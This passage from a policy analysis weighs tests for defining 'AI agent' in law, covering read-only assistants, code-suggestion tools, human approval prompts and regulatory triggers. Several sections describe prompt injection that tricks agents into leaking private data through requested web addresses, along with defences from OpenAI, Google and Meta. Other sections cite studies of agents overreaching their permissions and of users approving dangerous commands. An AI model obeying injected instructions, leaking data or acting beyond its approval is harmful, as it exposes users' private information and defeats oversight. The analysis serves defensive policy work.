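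A definition wide enough to cover the planner and the recommendation system would also cover many chatbots that give advice. That may be sensible in a law against manipulation, where influence over people is the harm, but there is no reason to cover those chatbots in a law meant to prevent agents from deleting records or spending money.

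## Is a system that only reads information an agent?

The company document assistant runs one fixed search, while the web research assistant chooses its own searches. Both can retrieve information but can't change it, so they get the same result under an effect test, though not under tests of autonomy or goals.

| Test | Company document assistant | Web research assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect:** can it make lasting changes outside itself? | No | No |
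| **Capability:** can it do the task the law names? | Not if the task is altering records; yes if it is finding a document | Not if the task is altering records; yes if it is researching a question unaided |
| **Autonomy:** how much does it do without direction? | Very little, because a programmer fixed the steps | A good deal, because the model chooses each step and when to stop |
| **Goal-directedness:** does it keep adjusting its actions towards an outcome? | Barely, since it searches once and answers once | Yes, since each search depends on the earlier results |

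*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, helps explain the split. In its account, tools determine an agent's action space, its autonomy depends on how people configure it, and the complexity of the goals it can pursue depends on its model and memory. Removing every tool that can write therefore changes the result of an effect test but leaves the autonomy and goal results largely unchanged. These properties aren't fully separate, because the web research assistant couldn't work through many rounds without a search tool.

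Stein also collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol by February 2026. An AI model sorted them into tools for perception (reading data), reasoning and action, and human checkers agreed with 81% of its labels.

| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

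Half of the tools only read, but the share of agents that only read could be different, because an agent needs just one action tool to pass an effect test. Developers publish these tools in packages, and about 58% of the packages contain at least one action tool. The download figures cover only some of the tools and count installations rather than use.

### What "read-only" means on the web

A browser normally opens a page by sending a GET request. *HTTP Semantics*, the current web standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, classes GET as "safe", meaning "essentially read-only". The label depends on what the sender asks for, so a request is still safe if the server's log of visits fills its storage and makes the server fail, because the sender didn't ask for that and "cannot be held accountable" for it.

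Some websites put an action in the address. The IETF's example is editing software that uses addresses such as "page?do=delete". A program that requests every link it finds, perhaps to build a search index, could delete pages while only trying to read them.

*Fighting RFCs with RFCs* (Willison, 2005) described reports that Google's Web Accelerator was loading links in advance inside password-protected applications. It could in effect click every "delete this" link, and it bypassed the confirmation prompts. The HTTP standard at the time said only that GET "SHOULD NOT" be used for anything except retrieval. The current standard requires site owners to disable unsafe actions when they are requested through a safe method such as GET.

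Holding the site's owner responsible makes sense when the visitor is a simple program that treats all links alike. It makes less sense for an AI agent, because the text the model receives includes the link's label. If a research assistant follows a link marked "cancel this order", its operator can't easily argue that the cancellation was unforeseeable. A legal definition that borrowed the idea of a safe request should therefore excuse a change only if nothing in the agent's input suggested it would happen.

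The web research assistant can't log in anywhere, which protects it from most links of this kind. A version that used its owner's accounts could open the same "delete this" links as the Web Accelerator, even if its tools could only open pages. An inspector would need to know which accounts a reading tool can use as well as what the tool is supposed to do.

Developers can also classify a tool by testing what it changes instead of relying on its purpose. *PowerDAG* (2026) describes an agentic system for analysing electricity distribution grids. Its developers label a tool "write" if it changes any persistent object and "read" if it doesn't, and they check the labels by comparing the environment before and after each call. This catches immediate side effects that might not be obvious from a tool's name. The developers can do this because they can inspect the whole environment, but someone running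 a web research assistant can't examine the databases of every site it visits. The comparison also can't show whether the agent gave away information, because copying a file's contents elsewhere doesn't change the file.

### Reading can give information away

Every web request sends the requested address to the site that receives it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that sites commonly log these addresses. If an attacker tricks a model into requesting an address that contains private information, the attacker can read that information in the site's log. The user may not notice, because software can send such a request in the background while loading an image or previewing a link. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in AI agents and found that, in the least restrictive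 ones, reading a malicious page could expose content from another site.

An effect test handles this leak badly. The only lasting change is a log entry on the attacker's server. If a drafter excluded routine record-keeping so that ordinary page visits wouldn't count as effects, the leak wouldn't count either. Its log entry differs from that of an ordinary visit only in what it contains and who reads it.

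NIST's request for information also lists threats to confidentiality among the risks agents may pose. A leak breaches confidentiality even if the original data is unchanged. The external-state wording covers leaks from agents that can make lasting changes, such as a coding agent with access to customer records, but it leaves out an agent that can leak information and can't alter anything.

A regulator couldn't solve the problem by treating GET requests as reading and all others as acting. The IETF advises against putting sensitive information in web addresses and notes that developers often use POST instead, which carries the information in the body of the request. But POST can create or change things, so the HTTP standard doesn't class it as safe. A search form that put a patient's name in the address would therefore count as reading, but switching it to POST to protect the name would make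 it count as acting, even though it ran the same search.

Some disclosures involve no attacker. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes deliberate data theft through an agent's tools from accidental exposure, in which an agent includes sensitive information in an answer, a log or a tool call. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) identifies five categories of leakage, including disclosing information to the wrong audience and retrieving more than a task requires.

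The document assistant could do both without any connection to the web. Suppose its search covers the personnel folder. An employee who asks about sick leave might receive an answer based on a colleague's medical note. That would harm the colleague's privacy even though no file changed and nothing left the company.

### How engineers separate reading from acting

OpenAI lets its agents load a web address automatically only if an independent index of the public web already contains that exact address. The company builds the index without access to users' conversations, so an address in it is unlikely to contain a user's secrets. If the index doesn't contain the address, the agent tries another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites insufficient, partly because a trusted site can redirect a visitor to an untrusted one.

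According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the same check applies to searches and page visits in Deep Research, the company's product for long research tasks. Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in material an agent reads. OpenAI lists following a link among the abilities that can become dangerous when an agent also reads untrusted content. It therefore doesn't assume that a product built for reading is harmless.

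*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a Google design that separates reading from acting more explicitly. The design keeps two lists of websites for each task. The agent may read content from readable sites, and it may also click and type on writable ones. A separate component that doesn't see untrusted web content decides which sites are relevant enough to add. If a user wants to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe page could be readable and the grocery shop writable.

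The lists restrict where information can go as well as what the agent can change. Data from the readable sites can pass only to the writable ones, and Chrome limits web addresses written by the model to known public ones. The agent must also get the user's confirmation before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical records. This confirmation is required even if the agent hasn't changed anything, so Google treats access to some information as reason enough for human oversight.

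The simpler first version tracked only the writable sites. Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected users' tasks before refining them, and Parker mentions the need to avoid unnecessary friction. Keeping a list of readable sites is likely to interrupt people more often, because an agent may read dozens of pages for every one it needs to type on.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) puts changing things and sending information under one heading. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

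- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three shouldn't operate without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. State changes and communication are grouped together because an attacker who has hijacked an agent could use either one, for instance by having it delete a customer's records or send them to a stranger.

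Meta's example of a web research assistant has the last property because it fills in forms and sends requests to arbitrary addresses. The web research assistant among the test systems can't submit forms, but it can open any page it chooses. That probably gives it the property too, since Meta limits a travel assistant's external communication partly by preventing it from visiting addresses it has constructed itself.

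| System | Untrustworthy inputs | Private data | Changes state or communicates externally |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company document assistant** | Only if the files include material from outsiders | Yes | No, as long as displaying an answer doesn't load outside images or links |
| **Web research assistant** | Yes | Only what the user puts in the question | Yes, through the pages it requests |
| **Assistant that searches both files and web** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

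The combined assistant has all three properties, although neither of its tools can alter anything. Someone who reviewed the tools separately would see that one reads files and the other reads web pages, and might approve both. The combination is dangerous because a malicious web page could lead the model to include something from the files in its next web request.

Meta uses the word "agent" for systems with any two of the properties, but the Rule of Two doesn't define the term. Meta also warns that following the rule doesn't protect against other problems, such as an agent's mistakes. The rule still gives drafters a reason to doubt that lasting change is the only important thing an agent can do.

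### Two ways to cover disclosure

A legislator could widen "effect" to include disclosure, so that a system qualifies as an agent if it can change external state or reveal information outside itself. This would cover every chatbot, since an answer reveals information to the user. Excluding disclosures to the user would narrow the definition, but a chatbot that sends a query to a search engine would still qualify.

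A narrower version would cover a system only if the model can choose both what information to send and where to send it. The web research assistant meets this condition because it can request any address, but a chatbot that sends queries to one fixed search service doesn't. An inspector could check most of this from the system's tools and network settings. A product with a strict check on addresses, like OpenAI's, might fall outside the definition, which would give companies a reason to add such a check. SB 1106's exclusion for systems without network egress was cruder because it depended on whether a system could send out any traffic.

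The other remedy is to keep the effect test unchanged and add a separate test for access to sensitive data. Anthropic told NIST that serious harms could follow as agents gain access to "more sensitive data and more consequential actions", which treats the two as distinct sources of risk. A data test would cover the document assistant if its search included personnel files, even if it could never send them anywhere.

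The difficulty is deciding which data is sensitive. Chrome uses a fixed list of sites, which is easy to apply but will miss some sensitive data. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* includes cases in which information that isn't sensitive in isolation reaches the wrong audience. For instance, a staff rota is harmless on an office noticeboard but could help someone stalking an employee.

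| Rule | Company document assistant | Web research assistant | Assistant that searches both |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's external-state wording | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Effect widened to disclosure, where the model chooses the content and destination | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Separate test for sensitive data | Covered if the files are sensitive | Not covered | Covered if the files are sensitive |
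| Both disclosure and sensitive data required | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the files are sensitive |

A definition that requires both conditions covers the assistant that could send a company's private files to an outsider. It would not cover the case of the medical note shown to the wrong employee, but better access controls would address that problem more directly than a definition of agents could.

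Another advantage of a separate data test is that a statute could cover the document assistant without calling it an agent. The statute could apply some duties to AI agents and others to any AI system with access to sensitive data. The word "agent" would then stay closer to ordinary usage, and the effect test would still depend on what a system can change, which is a relatively clear question.

### The case for leaving read-only systems out

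The main argument for excluding read-only systems is the burden of regulating them as agents. Searching for information is one of the most common uses of AI, and a broad disclosure test would apply the same rules to a student's research assistant as to an agent that moves money. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, told NIST that blanket rules could hold back useful AI "without meaningfully improving privacy and security outcomes". Its members would have to pay to comply with such rules, so it has an interest in making this argument. But the argument has force here, because many duties meant for agents, such as providing a way to undo changes, would achieve nothing if applied to a system that can't make changes.

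Existing law also covers some of the harm. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation counts retrieving and consulting personal data as processing, so its duties already apply to the document assistant. The IETF notes that laws often restrict what operators may do with server logs, although an attacker who set up a site to collect secrets is unlikely to obey them. Data protection law doesn't protect information that isn't about people, such as the design of an unreleased product. A company has to rely mainly on contracts and trade secret law to protect that information, and these usually offer a remedy only after a leak.

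That delay matters because nobody can reliably reverse a disclosure. Replit's user recovered his deleted database, but a company can't make customer records private again once a stranger has read them. Stein mentions that mistakes by agents in real use have exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Stein attributes such incidents to agents with tools for irreversible actions, such as sending email or running code, so they aren't evidence against read-only systems in particular.

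An exclusion for read-only systems is therefore easiest to justify for a document assistant with no outside connection, or for a web research assistant with no private data. It is much harder to justify for an assistant with both private data and an outside connection, which a company may be able to create by changing a setting. The exclusion should apply to a particular set-up, and end when someone gives the assistant access to both private files and the open web.

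## Is a tool that only suggests code an agent?

Many products fall between two of the six test systems, the code-suggestion tool and the coding agent. They differ mainly in what a person has to do before the model's output changes anything.

| Arrangement | What the model produces | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggested line** | The next few words or lines, shown in the editor | Presses a key to insert them |
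| **Edit awaiting acceptance** | Changes to existing files, shown as additions and deletions | Accepts or rejects them before they take effect |
| **Proposed change set** | A finished piece of work in a separate copy of the program | Reviews it and merges it into the main version |
| **Command with approval** | A command, such as one that installs software or deletes a folder | Clicks "approve" before the scaffold runs it |
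| **Automatic command** | The same command | Nothing, unless they choose to interrupt |

### Where the answers change

An effect test is easy to apply at both ends of this range. A suggested line does not change the file until the programmer acts, while a command that runs automatically can change files, machines or accounts.

Proposed code changes don't alter the main version of a program until somebody merges them, but programmers usually receive them as a pull request, a formal request to merge that appears on a site the whole team uses. Posting one creates a lasting record, and may notify colleagues and start automated tests before anyone has read the code. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists creating pull requests among the concrete actions of coding agents. On a strict reading of NIST's external-state wording, creating a pull request is enough to make a tool an agent.

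Tools that need approval to run commands are harder to classify. An effect test can exclude persuasive chatbots by ignoring any effect that depends on a further human decision. But that rule also excludes a coding agent that asks for approval before every command, even if an approved command wipes a disk.

The result of a capability test depends more on what the product can do than on how it is currently set up. If a user can switch a product from suggesting code to running commands automatically, it is capable of running commands even while it only suggests lines. Under a goal test, the answer changes when the model starts revising its work in response to results, for instance by running the program's tests and trying another fix when one fails. The goal is the same whether or not someone approves each command.

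Autonomy doesn't rise steadily from one end of the range to the other. An agent preparing a change set may work alone for an hour before anyone looks, while one that needs approval for commands may stop every minute. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes agents as carrying out intermediate steps without approval for each one, but its range of autonomy starts with confirmation of every action, so an agent at that starting point wouldn't fit the description.

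| Arrangement | Effect | Capability to run commands | Autonomy | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Suggested line** | No | Only if the user can switch on another mode | Very low | Little sign of it |
| **Edit awaiting acceptance** | No | Only if the user can switch on another mode | Low | Little, unless the model tests and revises |
| **Proposed change set** | Yes, once posted | Yes, if the model can run tests | Often high until the review | Yes, if the model tests and revises |
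| **Command with approval** | Depends on what approval does | Yes | Low to moderate | Yes |
| **Automatic command** | Yes | Yes | High | Yes |

### When a setting moves a product

Anthropic recently changed when its coding agent, Claude Code, needs a user's approval to act, but the product remained the same. By default, Claude Code used to ask before every file write and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August 2026, the company changed the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. An automated check now reviews each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Enterprise customers initially kept the old default, and any user can switch modes with a keyboard shortcut.

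Under an autonomy test with a threshold at human approval, Claude Code would have counted as an agent for some customers that day and not for others. An effect test based on what the system is "capable of" would have given the same result before and after, because the tools and permissions stayed the same.

Many users had already stopped approving every command. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially the same as allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

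Other products require fewer approvals but don't eliminate them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask the user to approve a whole plan, as the coding agent Devin does, or to give one permission for an entire session. The user still makes a decision, but before seeing the individual commands. E-SIGN's definition of an electronic agent refers to review at the time of the action, so a permission given an hour earlier would not count as review.

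### What a person accepts

A person can see more of what will change when accepting a suggested line of code than when approving a command, although in both cases a model writes text, the person presses a key and software does the rest. The suggested line is itself the change, so a programmer who reads it knows exactly what will enter the file. A command causes changes that its text may not show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, and the user may never have seen that code.

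Visibility also has limits, because a programmer can in principle see all of a 4,000-line edit and still have no realistic chance of understanding it in a few hours. A suggested line usually does nothing until a person runs the program, which gives the programmer a second chance to catch a mistake. But if the programmer's tools run tests whenever a file changes, accepting a line also runs it.

### How carefully people check

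Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this figure is hard to interpret because most prompts probably concern safe commands that deserve approval. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently do push back when they can follow what they are being asked to approve. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* suggests that the difference may arise because plans and previews of edits give users the most information, while most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line.

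Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study of what happens when a command is dangerous. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, but no dangerous command ever ran.

| Who or what reviewed the command | Dangerous commands blocked |
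|---|---|
| Testers, overall | 13.6% (143 of 1,053) |
| Testers, early in a session | About 17% |
| Testers, after 50 or more prompts | About 5% |
| The automated check, given the same commands | 89% (937 of 1,053) |

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects and may have read less carefully. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its automated check beat human review. The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, although testers who approved everything without reading may also have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner. Even if careful programmers caught four times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss nearly half.

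A smaller experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It compared approval of each action, automated review, and rules that users wrote in advance. The 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, with prompts that described each action without recommending approval. According to the summary in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the users' own rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. A person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions at the time.

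In reports from real use, agents sometimes acted without the user's approval, and users sometimes approved actions without enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval was a factor in 80, and prompts with too little information were a factor in 31. These counts can't show how often approval prevents harm, because a user who stops a bad command has little reason to report it.

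Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about their own habits. The practitioners mostly judged agents by what they could observe, such as changed files and logs, and were less sure what happened out of view. They said how closely they checked an agent depended on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. They also want tools to distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what its user intended. For example, letting an agent run Python doesn't mean agreeing to every Python program it might write.

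Reviewing a finished change set seems easier to do well than answering a prompt in the middle of a task, because the reviewer can see all the changes together. But among the earlier studies that Salerno and colleagues summarise, one found that teams merged pull requests co-authored by AI faster than human-only ones, with fewer comments and reviews. That could mean that reviewers scrutinised them less, or that people give AI the easier work. An eye-tracking study found that developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but didn't review it more thoroughly overall. In a third study, 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points during the task rather than once at the end.

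Clicking to approve a command is poor evidence that a person has made an independent decision. The click can still matter for liability, since an employer may reasonably hold a programmer responsible for a command the programmer approved. But if a definition didn't count the effects of approved commands as the system's, it would exclude agents whose dangerous commands people usually approve. Companies could also avoid such a definition by adding an approval prompt that nobody reads.

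In Anthropic's experiment, automated review blocked more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. But the review is part of the system, so it would be odd to conclude that a command it approves isn't the system's action. Good safeguards make an agent safer without turning it into a tool that only suggests code.

### How law already treats advice

Legislators and courts have had to decide when software that advises on loans, jobs and medical treatment does more than advise. Their rules concern decisions about people, so they wouldn't normally cover a suggested line of code, but they show several ways to make the distinction.

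#### A score that settles the matter

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for the information behind her score. The company described its method in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

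The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect someone. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score was itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient.

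The CJEU worried about a gap in protection. If the score were only a "preparatory act", the agency wouldn't have to explain it because the agency had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the score was calculated. A similar gap can arise when a user approves an opaque command. The agent's provider can point to the user's approval, even though the user doesn't know what the command did.

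The similarity between the banks' near-automatic refusals and the 97% approval rate is not enough to apply the ruling to coding agents. People may approve nearly everything because nearly everything deserves approval. The 13.6% figure is better evidence of reliance because it concerns what happens when the advice is wrong.

#### "Materially influence"

Colorado revised its AI law in May 2026 with the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision about a person in fields such as employment, lending, housing and health care. An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. If software ranks 200 job applicants and a recruiter reads only the top ten applications, the software has materially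 influenced the result for the other 190, although a person made every hiring decision.

Connecticut adopted a similar test for employment tools the same month, as Wiley Rein's *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026) explains.

Colorado also defines "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, be trained for the task, consider the primary evidence and not "default to the system output". A tester who approved a dangerous command without reading it would fail this standard. A person who receives an unfavourable decision can request this review, and the company must offer it where commercially reasonable, but the review doesn't take the system outside the law's scope.

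Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act uses almost the same phrase. A system in one of the Act's listed high-risk fields isn't classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work a person has already completed, and some preparatory tasks. It doesn't cover systems that profile people, so a credit score like SCHUFA's couldn't qualify as a preparatory task. *AI Agents Under EU Law* also classes recruitment agents that screen and rank candidates as high-risk.

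#### "Solely" and "primarily"

California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, applies from July 2027. Its final text, on the bill-tracking page GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If that were the only rule, a manager could easily get around it by glancing at the recommendation and signing it. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, mentions only this ban, but the law also requires a person to corroborate the output if an employer "primarily relies" on it. If that person can't, the employer may not use the output.

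The second tier is stricter but has its own weakness. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) tells employers that a manager will need to review material such as personnel files, peer reviews and witness interviews, but the statute lists these only as options. It also lets the reviewer use the data that produced the output, so a manager could check a productivity score against the same keystroke log the software used. This might reveal a calculation error, but not that keystrokes are a bad measure of an employee's work.

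The line between relying on an output and relying on it primarily is also vague. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that the business group CalChamber objected to "overly broad definitions or undefined standards". SB 947 addresses part of the problem by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it didn't primarily rely on the output or that it followed the rules.

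#### Advice that a clinician can check

US medical-device law is the most generous to advisory software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the exclusion in non-binding guidance, which it revised twice in January 2026. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software must meet four criteria:

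- it doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces
- it displays or analyses medical information
- it supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional
- it enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software

To meet the last criterion under the guidance, the software or its labelling should explain the data and logic behind a recommendation in plain language, and the output should point out missing or unexpected patient data. The FDA treats software for urgent decisions as failing the criterion because automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, grows when people have little time. For example, it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a tool that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from ordinary records, but it does intend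 to enforce them against one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Software that advises patients directly remains a device, because the exclusion depends on a professional's ability to check the advice.

By the same reasoning, a short code suggestion that a programmer can read at leisure would be treated differently from a repair that an engineer has to approve while a payment system is down. Even if the code is identical, the engineer has less opportunity to check it.

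#### What the software is for and how people use it

| Rule | When advice counts | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law after SCHUFA | Someone draws strongly on it for a significant decision | How recipients use it |
| Colorado's revised AI law | It is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome | Mainly how deployers use it |
| California's SB 947 | An employer relies on it solely or primarily | How the employer uses it |
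| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | It may materially influence a decision in a listed field | Mainly what the provider intends it for |
| US medical-device law | A clinician can't independently review its basis | What the maker intends and designs |

A developer can apply a test of intended design before release, but the test doesn't show whether people will use their chance to review. Claude Code's testers, for example, could have read every prompt. A test of actual use accounts for whether people review, but the developer may not know how customers use the product, and the result can differ between customers. Colorado gives developers disclosure duties only when they market, configure or sell a system for consequential decisions, while the companies that use it have duties based on use.

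### Direct effects or effects through people

Anyone defining "AI agent" has to choose whether to count only the system's own actions or also what people do because of its output. The wider definition would cover a code-suggestion tool, because programs contain lines that wouldn't be there without it. It would also cover systems that plan or persuade without using any tools.

But without limits, the wider option would cover every chatbot. Someone who repaints a kitchen on a chatbot's advice makes a lasting change outside the system. If the definition includes systems "capable of" such effects, a chatbot would qualify even if nobody followed its advice. The same reasoning would cover spell-checkers, search engines and weather forecasts, since they can also change what people do.

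Colorado's law shows how many limits a test based on influence needs. Legislators restricted the law to consequential decisions in listed fields and excluded calculators, spell-checkers, some spreadsheets, and tools that people use solely to summarise, translate or draft material for human review. They also excluded general chatbots, as long as nobody markets or sets them up for consequential decisions and an acceptable-use policy forbids that use. Two identical chatbots could therefore have different legal status because of their terms of service. An excluded summarising tool can also change a decision, for instance by leaving out an applicant's best qualification.

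Those limits make sense in a law about unfair decisions, where the field and the affected person are known. They don't suit a general definition of agents, which has to cover code, shopping and laboratory equipment. Direct effects are a better basis for the definition, as long as approval doesn't automatically exclude an action. One workable rule would count every lasting change that a tool call causes, whether or not someone approved the call, and exclude only text that a user has seen in full and chosen to insert.

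Under that rule, a tool that only suggests lines or edits for a user to accept is not an agent, but one that posts change sets or runs approved commands is. The shopping agent is still an agent even if it asks before paying. If suggested code causes a particular problem, such as insecure software in medical equipment, a legislature can regulate suggested code in that setting without calling the tool an agent.

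## Which definitions work as triggers for regulation and oversight?

A trigger is the condition that makes a legal duty or oversight step apply. The four kinds of definition are easier to compare as triggers if each is phrased as a single fixed question.

| | **Effect:** can it make lasting changes outside itself? | **Capability:** can it complete a task of many steps? | **Autonomy:** does it work without direction or approval at each step? | **Goal-directedness:** does it keep adjusting its actions towards an outcome? |
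|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company document assistant** | No | No | No | No |
| **Web research assistant** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Code-suggestion tool** | No | No | No | No |
| **Coding agent** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Shopping agent** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Rule-based thermostat** | Yes | No | Yes | Depends on the measure |

The tests give different results for two of the six systems. The web research assistant fails only the effect test, because it can carry out a long investigation by itself but can't alter anything it finds. The thermostat passes the effect and autonomy tests because it burns fuel and runs for years without attention, but fails the capability test because it can only switch the heating on and off. The two formal measures of goal-directedness give opposite results for the thermostat.

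Small changes in wording or set-up would produce more disagreements. For example, if the shopping agent had to ask before every step, it would fail the autonomy test but still pass the other three.

NIST requires a generative AI model, which would exclude the thermostat. The choice of test would then matter for only one of the six systems as described, the web research assistant. A legislator choosing between the tests therefore has to decide whether the duty makes sense for a system that only reads.

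### Duties before release and steps during use

Some duties, such as registering a system, assessing its risks or documenting how it works, apply before anyone uses it. Others apply each time the system acts. For example, a person may have to approve an action, or the company may have to log it, be able to undo it, or report it if it causes harm.

A trigger that applies before release has to depend on the system's design, settings and permissions, because there are no actions to examine yet. During use, the scaffold receives each tool call with its inputs before carrying it out, so a trigger can be much narrower and apply to individual actions. For example, it can cover a payment without covering the price comparison that came before it.

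#### Registration and assessment

S. 5051 is a US Senate bill on agents that act for users of large platforms. The discussion draft from Senator Mark Warner's office would require a provider to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before its agent uses a platform's interface. The FTC could let providers register by attesting to their own compliance. The FTC or a recognised certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration, and the draft doesn't clearly prevent the agent from operating in the meantime. Someone who runs an agent only for themselves also counts as a provider, so a hobbyist with a home-made shopping script might have to register.

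The user's authorisation triggers the duty to register, and this trigger suits the duty's purpose. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) describes a registry that would track designations, evaluate agents and catalogue trusted providers. An effect test would leave out software that only reads a customer's order history, but a platform has reason to want the registry's information about that software too.

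If registration were meant to prevent damage, an effect test would work better. For example, if a regulator wanted a register of agents that can operate water pumps, an inspector could check before release whether an agent's tools and permissions let it do so. The inspector would not need to measure the agent's skill or ask how often a person will watch it.

Capability matters more when a regulator decides how demanding an assessment should be. Two agents might have the same access to the pumps, but one running on a much stronger model could find a harmful sequence of commands that the other would miss. A law could use effects to decide which systems need an assessment and capability to decide how thorough it should be. The S. 5051 draft gives the FTC somewhat similar discretion to set special terms for agents in particular commercial settings, given the risks to privacy, financial security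 and personal safety.

Autonomy should be recorded in the documentation. The provider can state the highest level its settings allow, and the organisation using the agent can record the level it chose. Goal-directedness is a poor trigger for any of these duties because an inspector would have to run experiments to establish it. It is more useful within an assessment, for instance to find out whether an agent keeps pursuing a task after meeting a limit it shouldn't cross.

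#### Approval and undoing

In its request for information, NIST asked about "approvals for consequential actions" but didn't say which actions are consequential. Others have suggested examples. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a study of British AI regulation, suggests that the government may want to require explicit human approval for certain types of action by agents, and that agents could have to identify themselves for activities such as buying and selling products or making phone calls. Stein proposes human authentication for large financial transfers and legal registrations.

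These examples are defined by type of action, not by level of autonomy or skill. An effect test matches them most closely, but it also needs a measure of seriousness, because even creating an empty file is a lasting change. The simplest measure is a list of actions with amounts, such as payments above $500. An inspector can easily check actions against such a list, but the list applies the same way whatever the circumstances.

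*AI Agents Under EU Law* describes a more flexible scheme with four levels: a domain, a business process within it, a type of decision, and a single action. In customer service, for example, the process might be handling complaints, the decision whether to give a refund, and the action a $40 refund to a particular customer. Each action inherits the risk rating and oversight rules of the levels above it. Software then combines these with live information, such as the model's confidence or who the action affects. The $40 refund might go through automatically for most customers but go to a person if the customer had already received five refunds that week.

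Requiring approval according to circumstances, such as the software's confidence and the customer's history, would produce fewer pointless prompts than a fixed list of actions. It would also be harder to enforce, because an inspector would need to know what the software recorded about those circumstances at the time. A statute could set a minimum list of actions that always need approval and let companies add others depending on the circumstances.

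The request also includes a question about rolling back unwanted "trajectories", meaning sequences of actions. Suppose an agent changes a supplier's bank details and later uses them to pay an invoice. Restoring the old details won't bring back the money, so the company must address both actions together. A rollback duty therefore requires a record of how actions depend on one another, as well as a list of the individual changes.

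### A run of 200 tool calls

Suppose a coding agent is repairing a theatre's booking website. It makes 150 calls that only read files, logs and web pages, 38 writes in a sandbox where it tests repairs, and 10 writes to the team's shared repository. It then makes two changes to the live booking service.

The number of approvals depends on the trigger. If each decision takes the programmer 30 seconds, the broadest trigger requires over an hour and a half more work than the narrowest.

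| Approval needed for | Calls covered | Approvals | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tool call | 150 reads, 38 sandbox writes, 10 repository writes, 2 live changes | 200 | 100 minutes |
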